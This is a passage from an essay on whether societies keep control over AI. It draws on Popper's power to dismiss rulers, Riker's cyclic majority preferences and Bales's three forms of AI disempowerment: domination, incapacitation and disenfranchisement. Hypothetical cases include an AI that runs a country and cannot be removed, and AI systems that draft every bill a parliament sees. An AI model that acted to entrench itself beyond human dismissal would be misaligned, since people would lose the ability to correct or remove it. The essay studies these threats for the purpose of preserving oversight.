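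A minister's threat to switch off AI deters only harm that exceeds the cost of switching it off. If a year without AI would cost the health service £10 billion, and the supplier raises its price by £4 billion a year, the service loses less by paying. If the service keeps enough radiologists to manage without AI for an extra £1 billion a year, the supplier can impose only £1 billion of harm a year before switching off becomes worthwhile. But even harm worth £15 billion may continue if nobody counts the missed tumours, because the minister does not know that switching off would be worth it.

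A defender can answer that a switch never provided the capacity to reverse course if nobody would accept the consequences of using it. That is fair, but it means that most of the control comes from what surrounds the switch, such as monitoring, trained staff and a tested fallback. A harder case is a society that has all of these and can go back with little disruption, but can only accept or reject what AI offers.

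### Popper and the power to dismiss

Voters are in a similar position, and Karl Popper, whose ideas Collingridge built on, thought that this was good enough. Popper (1988), in *From the archives*, argued that political theorists should ask how a state can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, rather than who should rule, as they had since Plato. The best answer he knew was to let a majority vote the government out, though he did not claim that the majority would usually be right. He thought that the people do not rule anywhere but can judge those who do.

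Similarly, few patients could say how an AI that reads scans should work, but they could judge its results and dismiss it. Popper also held that no majority should have the right to abandon the rule that lets people remove a government. By analogy, patients could choose AI every year, but no majority of them would have the right to give up the means of dismissing it.

The obvious objection is that dismissing a government is not the same as steering it. The American political scientist William Riker accepted that voters could do little more than dismiss. DBx (2021), in *Quotation of the Day*, repeats his description of this power as "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto". One reason for such pessimism is that majority preferences can run in a circle. Suppose that patients fall into three equal groups:

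| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Doctors | Doctors and AI together | AI |
| B | Doctors and AI together | AI | Doctors |
| C | AI | Doctors | Doctors and AI together |

Two thirds of patients prefer doctors alone to doctors combined with AI, two thirds prefer the combination to AI alone, and two thirds prefer AI alone to doctors alone. Whichever one the service chooses, a majority would prefer another, so patients could keep rejecting arrangements without ever settling on a direction.

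Riker thought that such results should make people give up the traditional idea of popular rule. Ingham (2016) replies in *Social choice and popular control* with a formal theory of popular control. Even in this example, the patients have some influence. If all three groups would reject an AI that missed half of all tumours, a supplier offering one could not keep the contract. A veto can protect a society from outcomes that nearly everyone hates, even if the society cannot choose among the rest.

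The power to dismiss also gives people more control when a replacement is ready. Popper favoured a system with two large parties, partly because a responsible opposition explains what the government should have done and a defeated party looks for new ideas. In the health service, the radiologists who still read scans would be the opposition. Without them, patients would hear less about the AI's mistakes and could replace it only with another AI. Patients are also less able to judge than Popper's voters, who have felt the effects of their government's policies, because someone with a missed tumour may feel nothing for years.

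In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski defends a similarly modest view, that democracy is just a system that selects rulers through competitive elections. He complains that people have attached almost every desirable feature of politics to the word "democracy". People could overload the word "control" in the same way. A society that could always dismiss its AI might be unjust or badly advised without having lost control.

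### Bales's three forms of disempowerment

Some losses of power are harder to set aside in this way. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes three forms that disempowerment could take if AI systems seized power:

- Domination means that AI has illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise would not do.
- Incapacitation means that AI undermines people's ability to build good lives, for example by getting food and shelter or forming friendships.
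- Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Bales thinks that the case for expecting an AI takeover is speculative, and that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI. But his distinctions also apply to less dramatic situations.

Suppose that a well-meaning AI runs a country's army and economy, people get whatever they ask for, and nobody could remove the AI. On the goal-setting definition, these people may well be in control. Bales notes that, on one view of domination, having the ability to control people illegitimately is enough to dominate them, even without using it. On that view, the AI dominates these people, and we can identify the problem by asking whether they could take its power back.

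The same question is much less useful for detecting domination of a minority. Australia had the capacity to reverse course on Robodebt, since the government could have stopped it on any day of the nearly four years it ran, but the people who received its demands were still subject to a system they had no power to stop.

Incapacitation can also affect only some people, while the country as a whole can still go back. Bales points out that many AI systems, each taking a few resources, could together leave people without what they need. Suppose that firms run by AI outbid the residents of one region for land and electricity, while the rest of the country profits. The majority could stop this but chooses not to. The residents have lost control of where and how they live. Someone following Przeworski's warning might call this an injustice and not a loss of control, but Chin and colleagues insist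 that control always belongs to somebody in particular.

In one of Bales's examples of disenfranchisement, people keep most of Earth's resources and flourish there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Even if people could reverse anything AI did on Earth, and each of Earth's institutions looked sound when examined alone, people would have no say over almost everything that happened.

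Gradual disempowerment could produce a smaller version of this in a single parliament. Suppose AI systems draft every bill, forecast its effects and choose which problems reach the agenda. Members can easily reject any bill, repeal any law or return to an earlier one, but the only new laws they can pass are those an AI has proposed. This leaves them with little more than Riker's veto.

Whether this parliament has reversal capacity depends on what counts as redirecting. If asking the AI for another draft is enough, the members can redirect as often as they like. If they must be able to work out an alternative that no AI has suggested, they need people who can still research a problem and write a bill. Reversal capacity then includes much of what Chin and colleagues mean by setting goals. Parliament could preserve these research and drafting skills, as radiologists could preserve theirs, by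 doing some of the work without AI every year.
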